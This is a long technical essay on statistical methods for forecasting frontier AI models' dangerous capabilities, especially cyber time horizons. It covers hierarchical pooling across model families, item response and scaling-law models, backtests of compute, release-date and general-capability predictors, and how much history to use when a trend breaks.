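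The forecaster has to decide whether to give heavy tails to the family effects, the residuals, or both. If she gives them to the family effects, she will treat two models at +4 as signs of an exceptional family. If she gives them to the residuals, she will treat a single model at +4 as a fluke, perhaps caused by a scoring error or leaked answers, and mostly ignore it. If she gives them to both, one extreme result from a new family will be hard to interpret.

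### When families are not exchangeable

Partial pooling assumes that model families are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the data, the forecaster has no reason to expect any particular family to perform better or worse than the others. The assumption fails if she knows that a developer trained its models for the skill being forecast.

There are signs that developers specialise. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) gave each of 179 AI models a single ability score and used it to predict results on 38 benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than predicted on coding. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic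 and Google optimise for different things.

The forecaster can repair the assumption by adding what she knows as a predictor:

y = m + gz + a + b + e

Here z is 1 if the developer trained the family for the skill and 0 if not, and g is the average benefit of that training. The trend m now describes families without that training. Families need to be exchangeable only with others that have the same z.

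Suppose g is 0.9 doublings, and τ_F is still 0.5 among families with the same z. A specialised family with two models averaging +1.2 is 0.3 above the +0.9 expected from its training. Adding a third of that difference to g gives an estimate of +1.0, compared with +0.4 without g. A specialised family with no tested models gets +0.9 instead of zero.

This repair needs several specialised families to estimate g, and developers don't always disclose what they trained for. As with the list of classes, the forecaster has to settle z before looking at the scores, or the estimate of g will be too high.

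### From tested models to untested ones

Most work on hierarchical models in AI describes AI systems that have already been tested. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four ways of measuring uncertainty. On an agent benchmark, hierarchical models' estimates of the effect of extra reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of results. The paper also notes that hierarchical models are "largely absent" from AI evaluation practice. The US standards agency NIST found that a related class of models gave accuracy estimates similar to those of simpler methods, but estimated uncertainty more efficiently when well specified. Neither result shows that hierarchical models forecast the performance of new AI systems well, and Luettgau and colleagues list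 predicting one AI system's performance from others in its family as future work.

Item response models come closer to forecasting. Psychologists developed them for human exams, to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of the questions. The chance of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + exp(−d(θ − z)))

where θ is the ability of the test taker, z is now the difficulty of the question, and d measures how sharply the question separates strong test takers from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, found that the ability of a language model rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of its training compute. They used 6,612 checkpoints and 37,682 questions from ten benchmarks. After a one-time calibration, 50 questions per benchmark were enough to match or beat the decision accuracy of traditional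 methods.

An ability estimate from one benchmark also predicts scores on others that measure the same ability, which would help a forecaster whose cyber test has no hard tasks left. But this method gives each language model its own slope and intercept, so it is better suited to extending one model's training curve than to forecasting a new family.

Sloth was designed to share information between families. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, assume that a few underlying skills, such as reasoning and instruction following, explain scores on many benchmarks. Each skill depends on the number of parameters s and the number of training tokens t:

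skill = α + β₁ log s + β₂ log t + β₃ (log s)(log t)

The three slopes differ between skills but are the same for every family. The intercept α differs between families and represents how efficiently a family turns size and data into each skill. A weighted sum of the skills, passed through an S-shaped curve, gives the score on each benchmark.

Maia Polo and colleagues collected data on 30 model families and 12 benchmarks. In their main test, they gave Sloth only the smallest model of a family and had it predict the larger models' scores. Sloth often beat the alternatives, which included a single curve for all families based on compute alone. Its errors were similar to or lower than those of a version with separate equations for every benchmark, which suggests that reducing 12 benchmarks to a few skills loses little accuracy.

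Other tests they ran give evidence about the size of τ. On some benchmarks, a version with the same intercept for every family predicted about as well as fuller versions, which suggests that families differ little there. On AgentBench, which tests AI agents, they had to drop the family intercepts to avoid overfitting. Of these benchmarks, agent tests are the most similar to long cyberattack tasks, so a cyber forecaster may also have too little data to estimate family effects.

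Sloth pools the slopes completely but doesn't pool the intercepts at all, because they have no common distribution. It therefore estimates a family's efficiency entirely from that family's own results, even if only one of its models has been tested. In the example with σ = 1 and τ_F = 0.5, partial pooling would give a single model's result a weight of only 0.2. Sloth also usually needs at least one result from the family it is predicting.

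In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) treat each family's intercepts as a random draw from a four-dimensional normal distribution, with one dimension for each skill. To forecast an untested model, they draw values for the general equation, then a family effect consistent with the family's known results, then a score. Repeating this many times gives a prediction interval rather than a single number.

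This is close to what a forecaster of dangerous capabilities needs, but their data fit that purpose poorly. They used 285 open models in 170 families, an average of only 1.7 per family, partly because they count a fine-tuned version as a separate family from its base model. Their statistical guarantees hold as the number of families grows, so they offer little assurance to a forecaster with only five frontier developers to study. The benchmarks include school science and mathematics questions but no cyberattack tasks. A developer knows the size and training data of its own models, but often not those of its rivals.

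Very little work from 2026 goes further:

- *BayesAME* (2026) estimates a new model's benchmark score from earlier models and gives more weight to the new model's own answers as they arrive. This is much like partial pooling, but somebody has to start testing the new model.
- *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) predicts how models will do on hard tasks from records of how they solved easy ones. Having a language model compare pairs of records gave an error 5.3 times lower than assuming that new models match the average of those from the previous half-year. The method needs the new model's records. It also underestimated the first reasoning models in early 2025, which were not exchangeable with the models before them.
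- *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) produces forecasts before a system has answered anything, by asking a language model how well the named system will do. Language models put 77–80% of pairs of systems in the right order, but newer systems were harder to order. It doesn't use a hierarchical model of families and skills.

None of these fits family and skill effects to forecast a dangerous capability of an untested frontier model, so a forecaster who does this has no published record of accuracy to rely on and has to check the method on her own data.

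### Checks

She can start by leaving out one family at a time, refitting the equations and predicting that family's results. Leaving out single models at random is too easy a test, because other models from the same families remain in the data. When Maia Polo and colleagues tested a base family, they also removed its instruction-tuned version from the training data, and vice versa.

When all of a family's results are held out, the hierarchical model predicts them using only the trend, the skill effects and any predictors. To test the family effects as well, the forecaster has to keep the results for a family's first two models and predict those for the third. A few families are unlikely to show clearly whether partial pooling improves the forecasts, since in the earlier example it lowers the expected squared error only from 1.25 to 1.17.

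To check the prior on τ, she can refit with several priors. For the four families with averages from −1.1 to +1.2, half-normal priors give these results for the strongest family:

| Scale of the prior on τ | Average weight on the family's own data | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | +0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | +0.28 |
| 1 | 0.36 | +0.43 |
| 2 | 0.43 | +0.52 |

With the narrowest prior, the family's results barely affect the estimate. The other three priors give estimates within a quarter of a doubling of each other, which is small compared with the standard deviation of more than one doubling for a single new model. In this case she has to avoid a very narrow prior, but the choice among wider ones matters little.

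The last check is coverage, the share of actual results that fall inside the prediction intervals. Her 80% intervals should contain the result 80% of the time, but this is hard to verify with few families. If she makes one prediction for each of ten left-out families, six or fewer intervals will contain the result about 12% of the time even if the intervals are correct. If their true coverage is only 60%, eight or more will still contain the result about 17% of the time. Testing several models from each family helps only a little, since errors within a family are correlated. She should also look at the width of the intervals, since an interval from one hour to one year would have excellent coverage but be too wide to use.

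## What backtests show about compute, release date and general capability

Several groups have backtested predictors simpler than a hierarchical model by fitting each method to older AI models and checking how well it predicted newer ones. The main predictors are training compute and release date, which a developer knows in advance, and general capability, which has to be measured or forecast. Some of the most accurate results come from studies that measured general capability rather than forecasting it.

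### General capability as a predictor

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) measured how strong this tendency is by applying principal component analysis to the scores of 77 open models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. This technique finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then further sums that each account for as much of the remaining variation as possible. The first component, PC-1, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together for about 97%. PC-1 is roughly an average of all the benchmarks, so it serves as a measure of general capability.

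Their observational scaling laws link compute to a test score in two stages. With a single component, the equations are

capability = θ log C + ν

ln(p/(1 − p)) = β × capability + α

where C is training compute and p is the score on the test. As in Sloth, families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability, so each has its own θ and ν. The second line is the same for every family. If this is right, compute is a poor predictor across families, because two models with the same compute can differ in capability, but a model's capability predicts its score whichever family it belongs to.

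Ruan and colleagues tested this by fitting the equations to 47 smaller models and predicting the results of 30 larger ones. On tasks that earlier researchers had called "emergent", because models seemed to become able to do them suddenly, predictions from the capability components had much lower errors than predictions from compute. They also published their fitted curves in advance, and the curves held up on 20 more models four months later. On two benchmarks of AI agents, they held out the best tenth of the models and accurately predicted their scores from the weaker ones. However, the held-out group was very small, and included GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and GPT-4 on the other.

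In all these tests, the researchers already had the new models' scores on the standard benchmarks. A developer with a finished model can therefore use their method to predict its likely score on an expensive agent test. To predict the score of a model that doesn't exist yet, she would first have to forecast its general capability.

### Six ways to forecast the frontier

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, added that step. They compared six methods, two of which fit an S-shaped curve directly from compute or release date to the benchmark score. The other four go through a measure of general capability, which is either PC-1 or an Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the one they prefer. These two-step methods use a straight line followed by an S-shaped curve:

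z = cx + d

y = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ez + f)))

Here x is the release date or the logarithm of compute, z is general capability and y is the benchmark score. The researchers fitted the line only to frontier models, those that no earlier model (or no model with less compute) had beaten. They fitted the curve to all models, assuming that capability relates to scores the same way on and off the frontier.

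Suppose, with invented figures, that frontier capability is 2.0 today and rises by 1 unit a year, and that the score on a cyber test follows the curve with e = 1.6 and f = −3.52. Today's frontier model would score 42%. In six months capability should be 2.5, which gives a forecast of 62%. The first step, forecasting capability, uses the broad class of frontier models. The second step, converting capability into a score, uses only models that have taken the cyber test. The two-step method therefore already mixes broad and narrow evidence, although nobody chooses the weights explicitly.

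Pimpale and colleagues ran an expanding-window backtest on 38 models and six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. They divided the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and then to the first three to predict the fourth. The table gives the root mean squared errors for frontier models, on a scale where a perfect benchmark score is 1.

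| Method | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to the score | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The best method, release date through PC-1, had a typical error of about 8 percentage points. Forecasting through general capability helped in three of the four cases, but forecasting from compute through Elo gave the worst result. A forecaster could not have seen this from the fit to past data, because all four straight lines accounted for at least 91% of the variation (R² ≥ 0.91).

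Release date did well partly because the test covered only frontier models. In another test, Pimpale and colleagues predicted the scores of all the models in each later group from each model's actual PC-1, Elo rating, compute or release date. The errors were 0.068 for PC-1, 0.080 for Elo, 0.102 for compute and 0.146 for release date. Date predicts scores poorly across all models because developers release small, cheap models alongside their best ones. A forecaster who uses a date trend for a dangerous capability therefore needs to know that the new model will be near the frontier.

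The test sets were also small. Each group had nine or ten models, only some of them on the frontier, and some test windows were as short as two months. If each figure in the table came from ten independent errors, its standard error would be about 22%, and the gap between 0.082 and 0.125 would be only about 1.3 standard errors. The real errors aren't independent, because the same few models took all six benchmarks. The backtest gives some reason to prefer date with a capability step, but it can't reliably rank methods with similar errors, and it covers only forecasts a few months ahead.

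### The forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues then forecast scores on three agent benchmarks about a year ahead. SWE-bench Verified contains real software problems, Cybench contains professional-level capture-the-flag puzzles, and RE-Bench contains machine learning research problems. A score of 1 on RE-Bench equals the expert baseline. They predicted scores from release date by way of Elo, the second-best method in the backtest, because developers had stopped publishing the compute of most frontier models and many models lacked the benchmark scores needed for PC-1.

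One set of forecasts assumed weak elicitation and another assumed strong elicitation. Under weak elicitation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified using the researchers' own simple tools. With the best public tools, the same model solved 62%. Epoch AI's review of a 2025 forecasting survey gives the best scores by the end of that year.

| Benchmark | Forecast, weak elicitation | Forecast, strong elicitation | Best score at end of 2025 |
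|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | None | 1.13, on five of the seven tasks |

With strong elicitation, the software forecast was 6 points too high and the cyber forecast was 16 points too low: the best model was forecast to solve 66% of Cybench and solved 82%. The median human forecast in the survey, 62%, was also too low. On RE-Bench, the method's central estimate was that models would match the expert baseline around December 2026, about a year later than they did. The actual date was still inside the 95% interval, but that interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033 and was wide enough that the date was likely to fall inside it.

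The Cybench miss is a warning for anyone using a general trend to forecast a dangerous skill, because a forecast that is too low can leave a developer unprepared. The miss was 1.7 times the method's typical error in the backtest, but it is hard to tell which part of the method failed. If general capability had simply grown faster than expected, the SWE-bench Verified score should also have beaten its forecast. It fell short, which suggests that cyber skill grew faster than general capability. However, SWE-bench Verified may have a ceiling below 100%. Epoch AI estimates that 5–10% of its problems are flawed, and found that all the models it had tested had together solved only 87%. Faster general progress could therefore have raised the Cybench score while the ceiling limited the SWE-bench Verified score.

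Elicitation is another possible cause. Strong elicitation raised the forecast by 33 points on SWE-bench Verified but by only 11 on Cybench, and Pimpale and colleagues attributed the difference to how little effort people had put into Cybench. Better tools could have added points later without any change in the models. The researchers had also warned that their method ignored recent gains from letting models reason for longer.

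Pimpale and colleagues didn't make a forecast from cyber results alone, so the miss doesn't show that a narrow forecast would have done better. It is also a single error on one skill, so a forecaster estimating τ should count it as one observation among many rather than add 16 points to every future cyber forecast.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

PC-1 requires models to have been tested on the same benchmarks, and it stops rising once they score near the maximum on all of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids both problems by linking benchmarks through models tested on more than one of them. Ho and colleagues developed the method behind the index by applying the item response formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions.

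Ho and colleagues checked what a forecaster would have predicted at the start of September 2024 by extending a straight line through the frontier models' capabilities. The line would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress. They chose that date as a hard case because it came just before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Every model that later advanced the frontier was a reasoning model. Epoch AI's figures to mid-2026 suggest that the error would have grown with time, since the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. (On this scale Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.)

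The index also predicts time horizons better than most single benchmarks do. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models to fit a line from capability to the logarithm of METR's time horizon, which gave an R² of 0.85. The median R² was 0.62 among the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², meaning its predictions were worse than guessing the average, even though it tests software work, as many of METR's tasks do. A benchmark that seems closely related to the target can predict less well than a broad index when it has scores for only a few models. FrontierMath did better than the index, with an R² of 0.97, but on only about ten models.

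Ho and colleagues think the index overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks that most models have failed. If so, its forecasts for a new, hard test of a dangerous capability, such as cyber, would tend to be too low. They suggest extrapolating from a benchmark's own results when a single capability number may fit it badly, but this doesn't help if those results are all near zero.

### Averages are easier to predict than single tasks

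According to Pimpale and colleagues, David Owen tried in 2024 to use training compute to predict results on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks. He could predict the overall score but not the scores on individual tasks. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) describes a similar earlier finding from OpenAI, which extrapolated GPT-4's average result on programming problems from much smaller models, although some individual problems didn't follow the trend.

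Averaging explains much of the difference. Suppose scores on single tasks typically miss their predicted values by 20 points. If the misses are independent, the average over 25 tasks will typically miss by 20/√25 = 4 points. If each pair of misses has a correlation of 0.2, the average will typically miss by about 10 points, half the error on one task.

Work from 2026 mostly agrees. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes smooth curves for averages over many domains, while single tasks may improve, level off or get worse as models grow. It also shows that forecasts for single tasks can be improved, since replacing the usual S-shaped curve with a trained neural network reduced the average error across 66 tasks by 44%. *EdgeBench* (2026) reports the same contrast for agents that learn while working on a task, with jagged curves for single tasks and smoother ones for averages. *Forecasting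 Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that only a minority of scaling laws for benchmark scores extrapolate reliably.

Compute predicts scores best when one team trains all the models in the same way. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports a forecast of 0.3837 for a held-out model's average score, based on smaller models in the same series. The actual score was 0.3865. This result covers only one model and one average, but a developer with its own consistent series could try the same approach.

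Across developers, compute seems to predict the highest score a model is likely to reach better than it predicts the model's actual score. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates, for each amount of compute, the score that 98% of open models stay below. These ceilings were fitted to models from one period and tested on models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the ceiling was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. In advanced mathematics, newer models exceeded the old ceiling more often than the intended 2%. Overall, the average error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a ceiling that ignored compute, so knowing the compute helped only modestly. The test also left out new models with more compute than any in the earlier period, which are the ones a forecaster of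 dangerous capabilities most wants to predict.

Forecasters often won't have a compute figure. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined 62 AI systems and found no compute estimate for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including every closed 2026 release in the sample. Only seven of the 62 systems had both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon.

How well a general trend predicts cyber capabilities depends on what is being forecast. A success rate over a hundred varied attacks is an average, so a general trend may predict it fairly well. Whether a model can break into one particular network is closer to a single task, so the trend may be less reliable there.

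### Reading how a model solved easy tasks

Once a version of the new model exists, testers can forecast its abilities from its solutions as well as its scores. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, by researchers at LASR Labs, AISI and other institutions, tested this on 16 models from the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. The researchers used seven or eight models from the preceding half-year as references each time, and called a task easy if the three best reference models had all solved it. A language model compared the new model's correct solutions to easy tasks with those of the reference models, and the researchers converted its judgments into a forecast of the new model's ability on the harder tasks.

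This method had a mean squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for the baseline, which is the 5.3-fold improvement mentioned earlier. The errors were 0.26 compared with 1.39 in cybersecurity, and 0.14 compared with 2.14 in coding. The improvements in science and mathematics were smaller and not statistically significant.

The baseline, the reference models' mean ability, is easy to beat when models keep improving. If new models were typically 1 unit more able than those of the previous half-year, the missing trend alone would account for 1.00 of the baseline's squared error of 1.37. A forecaster who adjusts her analogues for elapsed time, as in the invented cyber example, would have removed that part of the error. The result shows that solutions to easy tasks contain useful information, but not that reading them beats a good narrow forecast by a factor of five.

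The method made large errors on the first reasoning models. For mathematics in early 2025, its squared error was 0.24 for three ordinary models but 6.20 for five reasoning models, all of which it placed 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. Hiding the reasoning text from the judge reduced the error to 3.37, so the unfamiliar text was at most part of the problem. The method failed to beat the baseline in four of ten mathematics and science tests from early 2024 onwards.

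For the newest closed models there is a further difficulty, because their developers usually hide the reasoning. In cybersecurity, removing it raised the squared error from 0.20 to 0.75. (A developer testing its own model would have the full record.)

### Asking a language model for the score

*How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (November 2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the name of an AI system, some public facts about it and a few sample questions, then asked what share of the questions the system would get right. Claude's estimates were about as accurate as estimates made by grading four of the system's own answers on one set of benchmarks and eight on another.

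Language models put 77–80% of pairs in the right order, compared with 64% for a rule that ranks newer systems higher. Most of this accuracy came from the name. In a separate comparison, Claude ordered 81.7% of pairs correctly when given only the name and 82.0% when given the full description.

The language model's advantage shrinks for systems that aren't in its training data, which are the ones a forecaster has to ask about. GPT-4.1 beat the release-date rule by 21 percentage points for systems from before its training cutoff, the date its training data ends, but was 4 points worse than the rule for later ones. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the rule by 8 points on systems released after its cutoff, but it was only 3 points better than a simple regression on the system's name, developer and release date, a difference that could be due to chance. Published scores on other benchmarks ordered these newer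 systems most accurately, at 83%.

The estimates may still be useful when combined with other evidence. When the researchers predicted accuracy from two general capability factors, adding Claude's estimate reduced the squared error by 42%. But the two factors alone were a weak baseline, explaining only 22% of the differences between systems.

### Which predictor did best, and the comparison still missing

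The best choice depends on what the forecaster wants to predict and whether anyone has tested the new model.

| Target | Best-supported predictor | Needs results from the new model? |
|---|---|---|
| Next frontier model on an established benchmark | Release date through general capability | No |
| Average score within one developer's series | Training compute | No |
| New model on an expensive or unfamiliar test | General capability, from its other scores | Yes |
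| New model on tasks harder than a saturated test | Comparison of its solutions to easy tasks | Yes |

None of these studies compares a broad trend, a forecast from a few close analogues and a weighted combination of the two on the same untested models. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) comes closest for recent frontier models. It predicts scores on four benchmarks of professional and agentic work for 96 model configurations. The error, in units of each benchmark's standard deviation, was 0.741 using release timing and scale, 0.474 using the model's average score on the other benchmarks, and 0.433 using three separate factors drawn from those scores. General capability thus predicted scores much better than timing and scale did. Allowing for different kinds of skill helped a little more, but that gain disappeared with a different family of statistical methods. The held-out models were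 not necessarily newer than the ones used for fitting, so this wasn't a forecast of the future. None of the four benchmarks tests cyberattack or biology skills.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) comes closer to testing analogues. One method predicts a model's missing scores from an overall level, an offset for the model, an offset for the benchmark and two shared factors, much like a crossed hierarchical model. Another gives GPT-5.5 the scores of the five most similar models and prompts it for a prediction. The second method did well when the prompt included the real names of models and benchmarks, but GPT-5.5 was then also using information about them from its training, so the result can't be attributed to the five analogues alone. Both methods also require scores from the model they predict.

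Comparing the methods reliably would take many forecasts. In the doublings example, with a τ of 1, a σ of 1.5 and three analogues, the expected squared error for a single new model is 3.25 using the trend alone, 3.00 using the analogues alone and 2.68 using the best weighting of the two. If the errors are normally distributed, the weighted method would need about 80 independent forecasts to have an expected lead of two standard errors over the trend, and about 140 to have the same lead over the analogues. Cyber results alone can't supply that many, so a test would have to cover many skills and several years of models.

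## Choosing how much history to use when a trend speeds up

Comparing forecasting methods requires models released over several years, and the pace of progress can change in that time. A forecaster who fits a trend line must therefore decide how far back to start it. This is another choice between broad and narrow classes, this time defined by period. A long history contains many models and gives a precise growth rate, but that rate may describe a period that has ended. A short history is current but contains few models. Statisticians call a lasting change in a trend a break.

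### AISI's two doubling times

In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber time horizons doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, based on models since late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Horizons that double every D months grow by a factor of 2^(12/D) in a year, which is 2.8 for the first estimate and 5.9 for the second.

The gap between the two forecasts compounds over time. AISI measured a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. From that starting point, the slower rate gives 45 minutes after one year and about 2 hours after two, while the faster rate gives 94 minutes and then about 9 hours.

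AISI checked the faster rate by leaving out one model at a time. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model produced the result. But every refit used the same tasks, so this range is not a margin of error. Only six of those tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. AISI had few human timings for these six and relied on experts' guesses for many of the shorter tasks too. If the experts guessed too high for the long tasks, all the recent models would look better than they are, and leaving out one model would not reveal it.

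Results from other tests are a better check on this kind of error. AISI calculated that METR's horizons for software tasks doubled every 4.2 months over the same period. The two organisations tested many of the same models but used different tasks, so mistakes in AISI's timings can't explain why METR's growth rate is also fast.

METR's figure also suggests another way to get more data. If the recent cyber record seems too short, a forecaster can add either older cyber results or recent results from a related skill. In this case, recent software results are the better match, because their rate of 2.9 doublings per year is closer to the recent cyber rate of 2.6 than AISI's earlier cyber rate of 1.5 is.

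### When older data lower the error

*Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) shows that discarding all the data from before a break can make forecasts worse. Those data add bias but reduce variance, and if the break is small enough, the reduction in variance outweighs the added bias.

Their proofs cover regression models, but an average is enough to show the idea. Suppose a forecaster estimates the current growth rate by averaging quarterly growth figures, v₁ from before the break and v₂ from after it. Let d be the change in the true rate and s the standard deviation of the noise in each quarter. If the noise is independent from quarter to quarter, the expected squared error is

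(v₁/(v₁ + v₂))² d² + s²/(v₁ + v₂)

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Using only the new quarters gives s²/v₂. Including all the old quarters is therefore better when

d² < s²(1/v₁ + 1/v₂)

Old data help if the change in rate is smaller than the standard error of the difference between the two periods' averages, so a forecaster should sometimes include them even when she knows the rate has changed.

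AISI's two rates are 0.38 and 0.64 doublings per quarter, a change of 0.26. The table gives the expected squared errors if the noise, s, is 0.5 doublings (an invented figure).

| Situation | New quarters only | With 3 old quarters | With 8 old quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 new quarters | 0.063 | 0.048 | 0.052 |
| 8 new quarters | 0.031 | 0.028 | 0.033 |
| 4 new quarters, change twice as large | 0.063 | 0.087 | 0.144 |
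| 4 new quarters, old data half as noisy | 0.063 | 0.037 | 0.041 |

Pesaran and Timmermann's general results have the same pattern. Old data are most useful when the break is small, few observations have come in since, and the old data are less noisy than the new. The forecaster should leave old data out when the break is large or they are very noisy.

As new models come out, the case for keeping old data in a trend line weakens faster than the table suggests, because the slope becomes much more precise as the line gets longer. Suppose frontier models scatter around the line with a standard deviation of half a doubling. Four models over nine months give a growth rate with a standard error of 0.9 doublings per year, while eight models over 15 months give one of 0.4. AISI's two rates differ by about 1.1 doublings per year, so a forecaster with four models had good reason to keep some of the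 older data, but with eight she could have dropped most of it.

In practice, a forecaster knows neither the size of the break nor its date. Pesaran and Timmermann simulated this problem with series of 100 to 200 observations. When the break was large, estimating its date and using only the later data worked well. When one of the breaks was small, the best methods didn't estimate its date. One of them made a forecast from every possible starting date and took the plain average, which reduced accuracy by only about 2 or 3% when there was no break at all. A method that calculated the ideal amount of old data to include usually did slightly worse than dropping all of it, because its estimates of the break were too poor. This resembles the forecast combination puzzle, in which estimated weights often produce less accurate forecasts than equal ones.

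AI forecasters have far fewer than 100 observations, so they will probably date breaks even less accurately. Averaging over several starting dates is a sensible default, provided each window has enough models. Pesaran and Timmermann suggest at least two or three observations for each number being estimated, which means four to six models for a straight line. Forecasters should average the growth rates rather than the doubling times. Weighting AISI's two rates equally gives 2.0 doublings per year, or about fourfold annual growth.

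A trend may also break more than once. If progress keeps speeding up, the oldest data are the least useful, but if it speeds up and then slows again, an old period may describe the future better than the last year does. *METR Time Horizons* puts growth in software horizons at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. It argues that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, will by then use a sizable share of computing budgets, so developers will no longer be able to expand it so quickly. In METR's November 2026 update, horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not yet appeared there.

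Pesaran and Timmermann assume that no new break occurs during the forecast period. Two models in April 2026 made that assumption doubtful for cyber capabilities.

### Two models above both trends

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than either of AISI's trends predicted. AISI couldn't say how much better, because the two models could complete almost all of its long tasks. Mythos Preview had a perfect record on the six tasks, while GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time and the sixth when AISI lifted the token limit. AISI left open whether the two models were an isolated break or part of a faster trend.

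Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) avoids the ceiling by combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks, some of them new and hard, into one index. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of a straight line through models since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Neither interval includes zero, so both models were probably ahead of the trend, but the size of Mythos Preview's lead is very uncertain. If cyber horizons double every 4.7 months, a 7-month lead equals about 1.5 doublings, with an interval of 0.6 to 2.8.

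The lead also applies mainly to exploiting known flaws, the skill most of the benchmarks test. Epoch AI found the evidence on discovering flaws much less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to finding flaws, so the increase could reflect more searching rather than a more capable model. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

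A forecaster should raise the trend for every skill if the general index jumped too, and otherwise raise only the estimate for cyber. In the general scores Epoch AI publishes, a straight line through the eleven record-setting models from September 2024 to March 2026 rises by about 13 points a year. GPT-5.5 was about half a month behind that line, and the stronger GPT-5.5 Pro was two months ahead. Claude Fable 5, which set the next record in June, was one month ahead. The 90% intervals for the GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 scores are about 6 points wide, or more than five months of progress, so none of these gaps is clearly different from zero. GPT-5.5's lead in cyber therefore seems to have been mostly specific to cyber.

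Mythos Preview is harder to judge because the evidence of a general jump comes from Anthropic's own version of the index, which relies mostly on internal benchmarks and produces scores that aren't directly comparable with the public ones. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* concludes from this version that Anthropic made about half a year's normal progress in two months. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, reports that progress on Anthropic's version sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.28, depending on where the analyst puts the break in the trend. Part of Mythos Preview's lead in cyber therefore probably came from general progress, but we can't tell how much from these figures.

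### What the 2024 break looked like

The arrival of reasoning models, which caused problems in earlier backtests, is the best-studied break in AI capability trends. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures of capability: the general index, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks. It then tested how well each curve predicted later results.

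On the first three measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fit best. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that bend upward smoothly predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so the data aren't enough to be certain that there was a sudden break.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't recently been training models for such conditions. It also had only about a year of earlier results, too few to detect a break reliably. The three measures that did accelerate consist largely of programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can easily train models on the tasks. A forecaster should therefore hesitate to assume that a biology skill sped up by the same amount.

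The date of a break is uncertain even with hindsight, and someone estimating it from the last three models will be less accurate. Another analysis by Epoch AI put the break in the general index in April 2024, with progress 90% faster afterwards, and the break in METR's horizons in October 2024, with progress 40% faster.

### When the nearest predecessor misleads

A very short history can fail as badly as a very long one. The shortest possible history is the developer's previous model. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on the Zero Energy network did not indicate that GPT-6 Astra would succeed in every completed run. OpenAI's risk ratings had the same problem. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for cyber capability, one level below "Critical", but after early tests of Astra it could not rule out "Critical".

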